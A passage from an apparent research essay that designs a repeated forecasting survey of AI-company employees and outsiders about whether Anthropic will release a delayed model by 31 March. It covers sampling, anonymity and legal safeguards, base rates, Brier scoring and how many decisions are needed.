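If both events happen, the second condition applies, so the wording of the first should exclude that outcome. The three cases then cover every possibility without overlapping. A separate panel would estimate how likely each one is, as described in the section on wording.

Outsiders can't see whether the classifiers meet the standard Anthropic has set for itself, so the researcher would ask the engineers who build them. Suppose the engineers give a 50 percent chance that the classifiers will meet the standard by 28 February. Managers who know the release process give an 80 percent chance of release if the classifiers meet it and 10 percent if they don't. Together, these answers imply a 45 percent chance of release.

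If the same managers put the overall chance at 65 percent, they probably overestimated the classifiers' progress or forgot about the cases in which the tests fail. The researcher can point out the gap and ask which figure they want to change. To score the engineers' part of the forecast, the researcher would need Anthropic or an outside evaluator to confirm the test result afterwards.

### Who should answer

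| Group | People | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff who build the misuse classifiers | 8 | Whether the classifiers are close to the standard |
| Anthropic staff who test alignment and security | 8 | Results that could extend the hold |
| Anthropic staff in product, computing capacity and sales | 8 | Launch preparations and promises to customers |
| Anthropic managers who approve or advise on releases | 6 | How the company interprets test results |
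| Staff in similar jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | 15 | How launches usually get held up |
| Outside forecasters | 15 | The public record and base rates |
| Panel for triggering events | 15 | Rivals' launches, security incidents and new laws |

Because the 30 people at Anthropic share so much information, their forecasts may be only as informative as those of a few independent forecasters. The sample therefore covers different jobs instead of many people in one team. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Whether colleagues disagree as much about their company's next launch is unknown, but this survey could test it.

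The researcher could ask staff at every participating developer about their own company's next release and about Anthropic's. Anthropic's release would then have forecasts from insiders and from people who do the same job elsewhere. If OpenAI's engineers predicted Anthropic's releases as well as Anthropic's engineers did, general experience with launches would probably matter more than inside information.

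The panel for triggering events should work separately and give its probabilities before it sees any answers from Anthropic. It needs people who follow Chinese and American developers, people who investigate security incidents, and at least one lawyer. Its questions would use the same events and dates as the conditional questions.

The researcher should draw names within each group at random from a staff list. Appeals through employee networks would be easier but would bias the sample. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that AI workers at several companies have formed groups, including a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, to press for stronger safeguards. Members of such groups may know more about risks than their colleagues, but they are also more worried, which could affect both their forecasts and their willingness to take part.

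Even a random sample can be unrepresentative if few people reply. Suppose a researcher invites 60 employees and the 30 who answer give an average of 60 percent. The average for all 60 could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, depending on what the others believe. If only a tenth had replied, as in the AI Impacts survey, the range would be 6 to 96 percent. A short questionnaire, a reminder and the company's visible permission would probably narrow this range more than inviting another hundred people.

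### Privacy and legal safeguards

Employees should answer the survey alone, because a group discussion would tend to produce the official view. A study covered in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) found that AI workers stay quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. A Delphi study avoids some of this pressure by keeping respondents anonymous, but it also shares their reasons with the group. At a company that compartmentalizes information, one engineer's reason could reveal something that another is not allowed to know, so the researcher should not circulate reasons.

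AIWI has a useful way of checking that anonymous respondents work at AI companies. It recruits through verified entry points and asks small questions that only an insider could answer. It also recommends that respondents use a personal device and a private network. But AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page and says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A respondent with a job at stake would notice this contradiction, so a survey should list what it records and how long it keeps the data.

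A forecasting survey cannot be quite as anonymous as AIWI's, because it has to follow the same people over several months. Each respondent could choose a code and keep it private. An independent custodian would hold the list of invited employees, and the researcher would see only codes, broad job groups and answers. If the survey withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, it could not report separate results for any of the four Anthropic groups.

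At a listed company the legal problem is harder than the technical one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening after it announced the training delay, Nolan reports. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News puts it, a rise of that size is worth roughly $90 billion. Employees' average probability of a release could move the price as well. The survey would therefore need the following safeguards:

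- Anthropic's written permission, with its lawyers approving each question in advance
- a ban on trading in AI companies' shares for everybody who can see the answers
- no payment for accuracy, since a personal benefit increases the legal risk to respondents
- no publication until the release, or until the deadline has passed

Delayed publication makes it harder to prove that nobody changed the forecasts. The researcher could solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the answers on the day each round closes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one digit in the file changes the string. When the researcher later publishes the file, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the published one. The file should contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could guess the likely answers and test each guess against the hash.

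Because of competition law, the custodian should also never give a company its rivals' answers, even in summary, before the decisions are public. If a developer learned from the survey when a rival expected to launch, that information could help the two coordinate without a formal agreement. Two people told The Irish Times that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

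Anthropic may refuse permission to survey its staff. Surveying former employees would not solve this, because many still have duties of confidentiality and may know about unannounced plans. The researcher could still survey outsiders and staff elsewhere who rely on public information, but would lose the group whose knowledge the survey was meant to test. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could collect the answers instead, though respondents might trust them less if Anthropic could end their access.

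Sealed forecasts can show how accurate practitioners are, but they can't help a regulator who has to act before March. In the meantime, the regulator could use the outsiders' forecast. If insiders did much better than outsiders over several years of sealed surveys, the case for giving regulators confidential access to insiders' answers would be stronger.

### Repeat rounds and adjustment

The researcher would ask the same people the same question on 15 December, 15 January, 15 February and 15 March, always with the deadline of 31 March. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, so the second round could pick up new information about the company's standards. If one of the triggering events occurred, the researcher would add a round within a week to see whether people responded to the event as they had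 predicted in their conditional answers.

Before the first round, the researcher must also fix a base-rate forecast. Few comparable cases exist, because developers seldom say that they are holding a model back. OpenAI released its open-weight model within a month of the second delay but took nine months to release the full GPT-2. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, a period so close to the length of the survey that the case can't be classified without exact dates. Excluding it leaves one success in two cases. Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to avoid extreme estimates from small counts, gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50 percent.

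If the researcher counted ordinary quarters instead, the base rate would be much higher, because Anthropic released new models throughout 2026. Either choice is defensible, but the researcher should make it before the survey. Otherwise, they could choose the base rate to make the insiders look better or worse.

The base-rate forecast should fall as the deadline approaches without a release. If a release is equally likely on every remaining day and has a 50 percent chance over the full 106 days, the chance is 39 percent with 75 days left, 25 percent with 44 days left and 10 percent with 16 days left.

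The first survey would have no conversion rates of its own, so the researcher could borrow the 24-point bias found in Google's internal markets and subtract all of it, half of it or none of it. If insiders say 45 percent, the three corrections give 21, 33 and 45 percent. Averaging each with an outside forecast of 50 percent gives about 36, 42 and 48 percent. The researcher would report 42 percent as the forecast and include the other two figures to show how much it depends on the borrowed correction.

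### Scoring the first decision

This invented example compares forecasts from insiders, outside forecasters and the base rate over the four rounds. It assumes Anthropic releases no qualifying model before the last round.

| | Insiders | Outsiders | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 January | 50% | 45% | 39% |
| 15 February | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 15 March | 85% | 50% | 10% |
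| Average Brier score if the release comes by 31 March | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Average Brier score if it does not | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The insiders rank first if Anthropic releases the model on 30 March and last if it releases it on 2 April. Asking four times still leaves only one outcome. The repeated rounds would have to cover many decisions to show how early insiders start to know more than outsiders.

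The researcher should score the corrected and combined forecasts as well as the raw answers, and change or drop the correction if it makes the forecasts worse over a long series. All comparisons should use the same decisions and dates, since otherwise a group could score well by skipping the difficult rounds.

### How many decisions are enough

Suppose practitioners claim that their company carries out 80 percent of its near-term release plans, while the true rate is 60 percent. The usual approximation for the number of decisions needed to detect the difference is:

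n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the claimed rate and p₁ the true one. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 36 decisions. An exact calculation, which accounts for the fact that a company can only keep a whole number of plans, gives about 41.

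| True rate, if the claimed rate is 80% | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 137 |
| 60% | 36 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 40% | 9 |

Comparing two companies takes more decisions. If one carries out 60 percent of its plans and the other 80 percent, a researcher needs about 82 decisions from each. Showing that insiders forecast better than the base rate is harder still, and would take about 157 decisions if the forecasts were as good as those in the first section's example.

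These are numbers of decisions, not respondents or rounds, and they were calculated on the assumption that the decisions are independent. If a researcher studies only Anthropic, and it faces four suitable release decisions a year, collecting 36 will take nine years, during which its managers and methods will change. Five developers with four decisions each a year would produce 36 in less than two years, but some of those outcomes will share a cause. If the outcomes of the ten decisions in each half-year have a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs nearly twice as many decisions, about 68, which would take almost three and a half years.

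The first dozen decisions would probably still reveal gross overconfidence, since nine are enough to tell a claimed accuracy of 80 percent from a true accuracy of 40 percent. Respondents' reasons may also show which factors they repeatedly miss. But anyone who reports after one year that insiders are right 70 percent of the time should give the margin of error, which for 12 decisions is roughly 26 percentage points either way.

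### Which decisions suit such a survey

The survey works best for decisions that developers make often, that outsiders can check, and that several people help to prepare. It suits questions such as what a company will release in the next quarter, whether it will publish a promised test report on the day it launches a model, and whether it will open a restricted model to all customers by a certain date. Decisions that individual teams make, such as whether to adopt a new monitoring tool, would provide outcomes faster, but the company would have to confirm those outcomes because outsiders can't see them.

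The start of pretraining is a poor subject for a public survey, since only the company doing it can confirm the date. A question about whether a company will abandon one of its safety rules is easy to resolve, but such changes are rare, and the few people who know of one in advance are unlikely to say so. Pauses are also rare, and often secret. A researcher could ask practitioners how likely a pause would be after a named event, but might wait years to score the answers.

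Some decisions also depend on agreements between companies. In September 2026 Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival laboratories, according to two people who spoke to The Irish Times. His staff could estimate his sincerity, but not whether the rivals would join. Surveying each company separately would show what each intends to do if the others slow down, but not who would move first. Role-playing the negotiation might be more informative.

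General releases may become less important. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, the question about general release would be easy to answer, and the most important decisions would be about internal deployment. Researchers would then need employees willing to forecast those decisions and evaluators with inside access to confirm what the companies had done.
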